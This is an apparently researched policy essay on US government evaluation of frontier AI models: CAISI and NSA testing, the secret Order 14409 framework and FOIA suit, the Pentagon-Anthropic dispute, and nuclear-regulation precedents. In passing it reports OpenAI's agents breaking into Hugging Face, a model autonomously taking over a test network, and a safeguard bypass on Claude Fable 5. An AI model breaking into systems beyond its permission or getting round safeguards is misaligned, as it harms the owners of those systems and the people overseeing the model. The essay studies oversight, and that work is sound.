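The halt was short for those reports. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published the results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed six days later. It published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CAISI published three evaluations in those two months, as many as it is known to have published in the year before the halt. No one seems to have announced that the halt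 was over, and CAISI is not known to have published a separate evaluation of an American model since.

CAISI has nevertheless published scores for American models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the Chinese model with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Mythos scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off. The report came out less than six weeks after officials reportedly silenced CAISI, partly because of Mythos. If the White House approved the report, it evidently did not consider the score dangerous to publish.

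The Kimi K3 assessment shows why speed matters. NIST published it on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. Security staff therefore had up to four days' warning that the model, once given a way in, had taken over a small, weakly defended practice company network by itself in one of ten attempts. The testers also explained that no defenders were trying to stop the attack, so readers knew not to assume the same result against a well-protected bank.

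Results on censorship have disappeared from CAISI's recent reports. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered censorship as well as security, and the administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish such findings "as appropriate". In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing them. He asked why officials had blocked its reports and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda. But the May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro has no censorship results, so CAISI probably stopped including them before the halt in publication.

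### The secret framework

Order 14409 calls for the benchmark to be classified, but not the voluntary framework for developers. When the White House finished the framework in August, an official acknowledged that it was unclassified. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the official telling Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The White House showed the framework to some companies. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that the decision to keep the framework from everyone else was "baffling".

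Pressure grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In September, the technology site TNW reported on a letter arguing that the government has a responsibility to share the parameters of its reviews.

### The FOIA lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests for the framework to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. It asked for the text, the names of the participants and the legal basis, and asked about the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

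The agencies produced no records, and Protect Democracy sued them on 1 September. Its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to search for the records by 15 September and release them by the end of the month.

Two weeks later the Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages, almost entirely greyed out. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except the names of two officials whose involvement in the discussions was unsurprising: Kratsios, the head of the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wondered whether "mostly blank pages *are* the policy".

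Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. Despite that agreement, the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director said that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. The letter came with an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes:

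- **The framework.** This is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- **A draft executive order.** It also has seven pages, and dates from 24 May, three days after Trump called off the first signing. The government cites it as the record that covers the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle.
- **Messages about trusted partners.** There are 28 of these, almost all emails, telling AI companies which partners may use a covered model before its release. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

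The index lists nothing about the terms for joining Gold Eagle, but it reveals more than the 132 pages did. The dates of the messages show that officials were clearing companies for early access before the framework was finished and were still doing so in mid-September. This is some of the best public evidence that part of the process is in use, although it does not show how much testing the NSA has done.

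The government gives several reasons for withholding the framework, including national security and the privacy of internal discussions and legal advice. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a record after someone requests it, but only document by document and with a senior official's participation. The letter's warning of "grave damage" to national security does not exactly match the wording of any of the order's three classification levels.

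As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims, and no later ruling is known. Protect Democracy can challenge the exemptions, and the judge can read the records privately before deciding. Judges usually give officials considerable latitude on national security, but may give less if the government cannot explain when and why it classified the framework.

FOIA is a slow way to find out about AI policy even when it works. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall writes that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025 and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. It took Protect Democracy 84 days and a lawsuit to get a list of documents, without access to the documents themselves. OpenAI released three new models in that time. Information about who received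 early access to a particular model can lose much of its value in weeks, though the framework's rules may change less often than the models.

### What critics think secrecy costs

Opposition to the secret framework extends beyond people who want more regulation. Juan Londoño (2026) criticizes it in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He thinks government evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. If a model fails after a business has installed it, a published evaluation could help show whether the business set it up badly or the tester missed something, which the business would have to guess if the evaluation were secret.

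Londoño also expects secrecy to make people suspicious. They may think a company passed because of its political connections, or that another failed because it lacked them. He accepts that the government should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model, the meaning of "state of the art" or the criteria that evaluators use.

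Protect Democracy points to a more practical problem with secrecy. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and METR published long accounts of what had gone wrong, which other companies and evaluators could use to improve their own tests. But they could not find out whether the government tests for the same behaviour. Outside evaluators may therefore duplicate the government's work, or wrongly assume that the government is testing for something when it is not.

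Secrecy also puts companies outside the process at a disadvantage. A trusted partner can use a powerful model to repair its software weeks before a competitor, which does not know how to apply. Independent open-source developers, who maintain a lot of the software everyone else uses, seem to have no way to join. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, calls this kind of secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". There is no public evidence of corruption in the choice of partners, but outsiders have no good way to look for it.

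Supporters of the framework could reply that Londoño has mistaken its purpose. The White House wants to give government and selected defenders a head start, as Semafor's columnist argued, and it can do that without reassuring anyone. This is a reasonable argument for keeping test results private, but it is less persuasive for keeping the rules on choosing partners private, because those rules decide which companies get an advantage.

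### How a pass can give something away

The case for secrecy is stronger than it looks, because even a pass or fail result can reveal a lot about the threshold. Suppose the government had announced that Mythos Preview was a covered frontier model and GPT-5.5 was not. Anyone with CAISI's ExploitBench scores could have guessed that the secret threshold was equivalent to a score between 41% and 57%. Each new announcement would narrow that range, and a developer that wanted to avoid a 30-day review could then try to stay just below the threshold.

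Surprising results would be the most revealing. If a model did poorly on public hacking tests but passed the classified threshold, foreign hackers would wonder what else it was good at. They might compare it with other models, find that it understood the controllers in water treatment plants unusually well, and conclude that American defenders were worried about those controllers.

Publishing who has access to a model, and when they got it, can also help attackers. A criminal who is saving an unpatched flaw might use it immediately on learning that defenders have just received a model that could find it. Thieves would learn from a list of trusted partners where to look for access to the model. Attackers could also use the list to guess which power companies had not yet had a chance to use the model.

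These are good reasons to delay some announcements and withhold others, but they do not justify hiding everything. Developers already advertise many of their models' abilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and Order 14409 discloses the 30-day limit. In the lawsuit, the government argues that it cannot reasonably separate and release any part of the seven-page framework. That would be surprising if the document contains ordinary rules about whom a developer should contact, how long a review lasts or how to appeal.

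### Dividing up a report

Suppose CAISI and the NSA have tested a new closed model from an American developer. It scored 60% on ExploitBench and took over a practice network in seven of ten attempts. It also found two previously unknown flaws in software that hospitals use for remote access. The testers found a way around the model's safeguards. The model also solved nine of 20 classified tasks based on a foreign intelligence service's methods, which was enough to make it a covered frontier model.

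The agencies could divide their report like this:

| Part of the report | Who gets it, and when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested, dates, testers, and which safeguards were on | Everyone, when the model comes out | Readers need this to interpret the scores, and it does not help attackers |
| ExploitBench and practice network scores, with margins of error | Everyone, when the model comes out | CAISI already publishes such scores, and they help companies judge the danger |
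| A plain description of the threshold | Everyone, at once | Developers and the public can see what the government considers dangerous |
| That the model passed | Everyone, after a fixed delay | Defenders get time to act before a surprising result attracts attention |
| The two software flaws | The software's makers at once, and everyone after users have had time to install a repair | Makers cannot fix a flaw they do not know about, but early publication would help attackers |
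| The way round the safeguards | The developer at once, and everyone after it is fixed | Other developers can check their own models for the same weakness |
| The score of nine out of 20, the exact pass mark and any disagreement among the testers | Cleared overseers | The numbers could reveal what defenders fear, but someone outside the testing team should check the decision |
| The classified tasks, private test questions and working attack code | Withheld, with a sealed copy in case of a dispute | Attackers could use them, developers could train models on them, and readers can judge most results without them |

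Publication has to wait for the model's release because its abilities are a trade secret until then. The threshold does not depend on any one model, so the government could publish a description of it today.

The hardest decision is whether to publish a pass. In this example, a pass would reveal little, since a model that scores 60% on ExploitBench is obviously good at hacking. But if officials announced unsurprising passes immediately and held back the surprising ones, foreign hackers would soon notice that silence meant a surprise. A fixed delay of, say, three months for every model avoids this problem. However, a hospital would then get the official result late, perhaps after the developer had released a newer model, and would have to rely on the public scores until then.

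The software flaws also need a publication deadline, or a slow company could keep them out of the report indefinitely. Many security researchers give companies 90 days before publishing. But flaws in some old industrial equipment have no practical fix, and in those cases the testers should warn the operators privately and give the details to cleared overseers. The NSA should not decide alone whether to publish a flaw, because it might want to use the flaw itself.

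CAISI already does much of this for Chinese models. Its GLM-5.2 report describes a private set of 30 malicious hacking requests and gives the results without printing the requests. CAISI could write a similar report on an American model with little extra work, but it would need the White House's permission and, for anything confidential, the developer's consent.

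## Conflicts of interest and control over the tester

The NSA has its own uses for the models it tests, such as looking for weaknesses in foreign networks. Critics fear that an agency in this position might be lenient with a model it likes, or discover a new ability and keep it for espionage. Civilian testers have conflicts of interest too, and CAISI seems to have had little say when its parent department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

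### The NSA's two missions

The NSA spies on foreign networks, protects the networks that carry American military and intelligence secrets, and publishes security advice for companies. Its director has usually also led Cyber Command, the military organisation that attacks enemy computer systems. When the NSA finds a flaw in widely used software, its spies want the flaw to stay open, while its defenders want the maker to fix it.

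Keeping a flaw secret can do serious damage. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its attack tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when attackers used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry worm. The worm disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. In January 2020, by contrast, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and publicly urged everyone to install the fix.

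The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a review board. The board's members come from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Energy, the Treasury and Homeland Security as well as Defense and the CIA. They consider how many people rely on the product, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, and how much intelligence it could yield. If they cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year, the board must reconsider any flaw it has kept secret.

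This is a real check on the NSA, but outsiders can see little of it. The government has said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but it has not said how many it kept secret. The NSA also acts as the board's secretariat, and agreements with allies or private companies can restrict what the board discloses.

The process would cover software flaws that AI testers find, but not a model's abilities. If NSA staff used an unreleased model to find a flaw in hospital software, they would normally have to submit the flaw to the board. But if testers worked out a set of tools and instructions that made a model unusually good at breaking into phones, the NSA could submit every flaw the model had found and still keep the method and use it to find more.

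In 2013 President Obama's surveillance review group recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. The government kept defense and offense together. There is a good argument for that, since defenders learn a lot from colleagues who break into networks. But it also means that the people who want a flaw fixed and the people who want to use it have the same boss.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

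Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was about using AI rather than testing it, but it matters to any developer deciding whether to give the NSA access to a model, because the NSA is part of that department.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department had cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the trouble began in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

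On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

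Hegseth used two laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She wrote that the department was free to buy from someone else, but that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

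On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

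Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. The department has a reasonable argument for refusing to depend on such a supplier, but it is much harder to see why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

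On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation that the appeals court upheld keeps Anthropic out of military contracts, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

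A tester inside the department could face pressure to report either good or bad results. Military commanders who badly wanted a model might not welcome a report that it was unsafe, while a department in a dispute with the developer would find a bad result useful as evidence. The department and the public may also want different things from the same test. When a model refuses a dangerous request, a public health official may be reassured, but a military officer may worry that the model could fail in combat.

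Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defence, has an especially awkward combination of jobs. He negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum that justified the designation. He is now building the Super Intelligence Force's system for developers to report breaches and jailbreaks, so Anthropic could end up reporting its weaknesses to him.

Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan and later joined Frazier in proposing government testing, has warned that governments could use AI to concentrate power in their own hands. He also joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. His warning applies to testing because the defence secretary can already blacklist a supplier. Through the NSA, the secretary also has influence over the threshold for covered models and a chance to use those models before the public does. A future secretary could favour cooperative companies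 without a written rule. Moving the tests to another department would separate some of these powers, although the president would still control both departments.

### The request to pause cryptography research

On 3 December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that any further work was to go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency.

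VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption in question, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

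The NSA has disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement of 5 December did not announce a pause. The companies said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks.

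Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack threatened systems in use, which may explain the difference. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), welcomed this kind of public research. He thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at finding weaknesses, because the world is replacing its old encryption.

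A suspicious reader could see the request as an attempt to control a discovery that the NSA's codebreakers would want. If the small team reported only to the NSA, nobody outside could tell whether the agency was delaying publication to protect the public or to read more foreign messages.

The evidence so far fits the defensive explanation better. The NSA publicly warned organisations to upgrade their encryption, sooner than the companies had expected, and issued instructions for doing so. Every foreign government that follows this advice becomes harder to spy on. The agency could still gain from the weaknesses, because it may be able to read old messages it has recorded, and some targets will be slow to upgrade. But an agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to stay quiet.

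VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". He said the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which he did not name, and he thought the government was acting sensibly. If he is right, the programme under Order 14409 is less voluntary than it looks, and a developer whose model the government rejects has no published rules to appeal to.

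### How Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos

The clearest example of the government stopping a model came from a civilian department. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards to limit its use for hacking. An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic later identified the researchers as Amazon's, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic but also makes competing models.

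On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. The department uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce fairly regularly sends them to companies that sell chips to China, and does not publish them. This letter was far broader, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos or Fable, even one of its own employees in the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everybody.

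The letter relied on two legal powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A department regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

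Mayer Brown, a law firm, considered both uses novel. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export if nobody transferred the underlying technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some members thought it lacked that power. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country.

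Anthropic disputed the technical case as well. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, the supposed bypass involved asking the model to read a program and identify its flaws, a task that defenders do every day and that other public models could also do. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted that power to come from a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

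CAISI existed to answer this kind of question. Its staff had apparently tested Fable days earlier, and on 15 June its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Lutnick joined the talks that day by phone from a summit in France. The two sides could not agree on whether the concern was valid.

According to Transformer, which drew partly on Politico's reporting, the discussions also involved Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, several White House aides and Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, pushed for terms friendlier to the industry. Lutnick signed the letters, but he was apparently not the most influential person in the argument.

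Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, a German broadcaster. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He did not publish any test that Fable had failed in early June and passed by the end of the month.

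### Did a civilian home protect technical judgement?

CAISI was in a different department from the military, but it had no independence from its own secretary, Lutnick. He could sign the order without consulting the centre, publishing its findings or explaining why he disagreed with them. Officials had reportedly already told CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

CAISI's findings on Fable are not public, so it is unclear whether Lutnick overruled his own experts. They may have agreed that the bypass was dangerous, or thought the restrictions absurd. Fall's meetings with Anthropic may also have helped the two sides reach an agreement. But without access to CAISI's advice, the public could not use it to judge Lutnick's decision, and outside experts could not correct any errors in it.

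The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes speculation that the restrictions were linked to the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic. The administration's allies denied this, and there is no public proof of a link. Transformer reported that officials had removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director partly because of the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. Burns could have faced a conflict of interest when testing Anthropic's models, but the usual remedy is to have someone else run those tests.

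The Brennan Center also points out that Commerce acted before the classified testing under Order 14409 could have started. Putting the NSA in charge of the tests would not have prevented the restrictions, because the secretary could have ignored the agency's results as easily as CAISI's.

A statute could require the secretary to get a written technical assessment before restricting a model, and to give copies to the developer and the relevant committees of Congress. In an emergency, the secretary could act first and send the assessment within a week. The secretary could still reject the advice, but would have to do so on the record. This would be useful whether CAISI or the NSA wrote the assessment.

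### Who can correct a tester

Order 14409 does not give developers a way to appeal, but the NSA still has overseers. Congress created them by law, so they remain in place even though the order does not mention them.

| Check | On the NSA | On CAISI and Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Committees of Congress | Intelligence and armed services committees, often in closed session | Science and commerce committees, usually in public |
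| Inspectors general | The NSA's own and the Pentagon's | The Commerce Department's |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditors | Can audit, but cannot sue for records on activities the president designates as foreign intelligence | Can audit, and can usually sue for records |
| Courts | Can hear challenges, but the government may withhold secret evidence | Can review many decisions, but the export control law limits ordinary review |
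| Appeal inside government | None publicly known for a test result | None for a test result, though many export decisions are open to appeal |

The intelligence committees can learn more than any outside expert. By law, intelligence agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of their activities, and the committees' cleared staff could ask to see the classified benchmark. But the staff could not tell the public what was in it, and few of them are likely to know how to test a frontier model. The NSA might also argue that testing an American company's product is not an intelligence activity. In that case, the armed services committees could ask to see the benchmark, since they oversee the whole Defense Department.

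An inspector general can investigate waste, favouritism or retaliation without waiting for Congress, for example by checking whether the NSA applied the same threshold to every company. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and the defence secretary can block an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though he must explain the decision to Congress. They also have less job security than the law suggests. In January 2025 Trump removed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but did not reinstate them.

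The GAO answers to Congress, so the president cannot simply order it to drop an inquiry. It would be well placed to compare CAISI with the NSA, and could check whether the two duplicate each other's tests or get different results for the same model. Such a review would take months, and agencies can ignore the GAO's recommendations.

Courts can give binding orders, which makes them the strongest check on this list, but they are slow. Lin's ruling came six months after Trump and Hegseth acted, and the appeals court's came a month later. Judges are also reluctant to interfere in military matters. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war.

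A civilian department does not necessarily face stricter court review. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control law from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a company has to rely on narrower claims, such as that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the Fable restrictions, claiming that Commerce had exceeded its powers. By 30 June Commerce had withdrawn the restrictions. Companies can also appeal many export decisions to the department's under secretary for industry and security. Kessler, who held that post at the time, had taken part in the discussions about Anthropic.

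A wrong test result would be even harder to challenge. If the NSA's testers accidentally left a password on a practice network, a mediocre model could use it to pass the threshold for a covered frontier model. The developer might suspect a mistake but could not see the classified tasks. It could stop taking part, but after the events of 2026 it might reasonably fear the consequences. An inspector general could find out whether the testers had followed their own rules, though probably not within 30 days. A court might decide there was nothing to review, since a label in a voluntary programme has no direct legal effect.

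The developer needs another team to run the test again. Engineers at one of the defence laboratories that Liu proposed in the Federation of American Scientists paper could do that, and so could CAISI staff with clearances. They would need the authority to see the tasks, a few days of access to the model and a way to report a disagreement to someone other than the director of the NSA. If CAISI made the mistake, the NSA's testers could rerun the test.

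## Nuclear, aviation and drug regulators as precedents

Governments had to decide who should control or check dangerous technology long before AI, and several of their decisions are relevant to this dispute. None is a close match, because private companies build frontier models and can normally release them without anyone's approval. By contrast, the US government owned the early nuclear industry, the armed forces own military aircraft, and a drug company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it.

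### Taking the atom from the Army

In 1945 the US Army controlled the atomic bomb and nearly everything needed to build one. The War Department drafted the May–Johnson bill, named after its sponsors in Congress, to control nuclear research in peacetime. The bill would have created a part-time commission on which military officers could serve.

Most of the scientists who had worked on the bomb opposed the bill. They wanted to exchange scientific information freely again now that the war was over, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A group in Chicago got help from Edward Levi, a law professor, the Nuclear Museum says. President Truman withdrew his support, and in December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon proposed a substitute that would give control to civilians.

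General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought McMahon's bill was too weak on security. He also objected to civilian custody of the weapons, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He lost the argument over custody but got much of what he wanted on secrecy. In February 1946, while Congress was still working on the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The bill had at first strongly emphasized open research, but late changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes. Anyone who passed on secrets with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

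Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five civilian members, and a Military Liaison Committee to advise them on defence. The Act also introduced the rule that some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it.

The new commission was civilian but secretive. In April 1947 one of its officials instructed staff to classify documents about experiments on people if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In 1954 the commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb and later chaired the commission's main scientific advisory committee. The McMahon Act also stopped most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The rules on secrecy mattered more than civilian control, which counts against the view of those CAISI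 supporters who expect a civilian agency to be more open with scientists and allies.

Congress put civilians in charge of nuclear technology and gave the AEC the means to control it. The commission took over the Army's nuclear laboratories and factories, along with tens of thousands of workers, so it gained expertise as well as authority. Nobody proposes to do the same with AI. A law that gave CAISI the NSA's role in Order 14409 would leave the NSA's hackers at the NSA. The AEC also owned the technology it controlled, whereas an AI tester has to get a model from a company that may already be selling it.

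### Why Congress split the commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had three jobs. It made nuclear weapons, encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations, and regulated the safety of those stations. A safety rule that delayed a reactor would therefore make the AEC less successful at promoting nuclear power.

The commission tried to deal with this conflict internally. In 1961 it put its regulators under their own director, and in 1963 it moved them to separate offices, but they still answered to the same five commissioners. At public hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its standards for cooling a reactor in an emergency. The following year, the commission asked Congress to separate its regulators by law.

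President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The act gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and weapons to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Another reason for the law was that the Senate Committee on Government Operations wanted to bring the government's scattered energy research together, in a year when the country was worried about oil.

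The same conflict exists at the Commerce Department, which promotes the AI industry and houses CAISI. The AEC's experience also suggests that putting the NSA's testers and spies in different offices would not be enough if both still had the same boss. But the comparison is imperfect, because the AEC could license a reactor it should have rejected, whereas neither CAISI nor the NSA formally licenses models. A testing centre with perhaps a few dozen technical staff would also be harder to split than a large commission was.

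A separate agency can still come under pressure. In June 2025 President Trump removed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners. The agency is now revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under an executive order, according to a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The letter supports efficient regulation but questions whether the agency has properly considered the combined effect of so many changes on safety and on its own independence.

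The 1974 law also left a large gap. NRC's *Governing Legislation* explains that the agency does not regulate defence nuclear facilities. For another 14 years, the department that made the weapons also oversaw safety at its own plants.

### Civilian inspectors at secret sites

During the Cold War, the government shielded its nuclear weapons plants from outside oversight to maximize production. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) says this seriously harmed workers and people living nearby. In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a civilian body independent of the Energy Department, to oversee safety at these sites.

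The board is supposed to have five members, all civilians with expertise in nuclear safety and no more than three from one political party. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), about 110 staff oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, and some work permanently at five of those sites. Staff need clearances for classified information. Under the U.S. Code, the board can see information about nuclear weapons where its work requires it, demand classified reports from the energy secretary, and issue subpoenas.

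It cannot write regulations, fine anyone or delay the construction of a plant. Its influence depends on a procedure that makes its advice hard to ignore:

1. The board sends the energy secretary a draft recommendation and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It then publishes the final version, leaving out anything classified.
3. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, and must publish the answer. The board can allow up to 45 more.
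4. If the secretary rejects it, the board either repeats or revises the recommendation. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must explain it publicly and to six committees of Congress.
5. If the secretary accepts it, the department has 90 days to write a plan and normally a year to carry it out.

When the board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, the president decides instead.

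In January 2024, for example, the board reported that Los Alamos had not analysed some possible accidents when moving radioactive material around the laboratory, such as a vehicle falling off a cliff. It recommended better safety controls there and stronger rules for all the department's sites. The board could tell the public about this danger without revealing how to build a weapon.

The board can keep pressing the department even after the secretary rejects a recommendation. After the department rejected a 2019 recommendation about tritium, a radioactive gas, at its Savannah River site in South Carolina, the board required it to report yearly on its efforts to protect workers there.

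In AI, a board like this would be most useful for checking the NSA's testers. Suppose its cleared engineers found that the classified benchmark exaggerated some models' abilities because a practice network was badly set up. The board could publish a recommendation to fix the network without describing the tasks, and the director of the NSA would have to respond publicly. Defence laboratories could also provide a second opinion by assessing models, as Liu proposes, but nobody would have to respond to it in public.

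The procedure is too slow for disputes about a single model. The 30 days for comments and 45 days for an answer already add up to two and a half months, but Order 14409 gives the government no more than 30 days with a model. A developer that thought the NSA had made a mistake would still need a quick retest. The board would be better suited to faults that affect many tests, such as a poor benchmark or a threshold that the NSA applied inconsistently.

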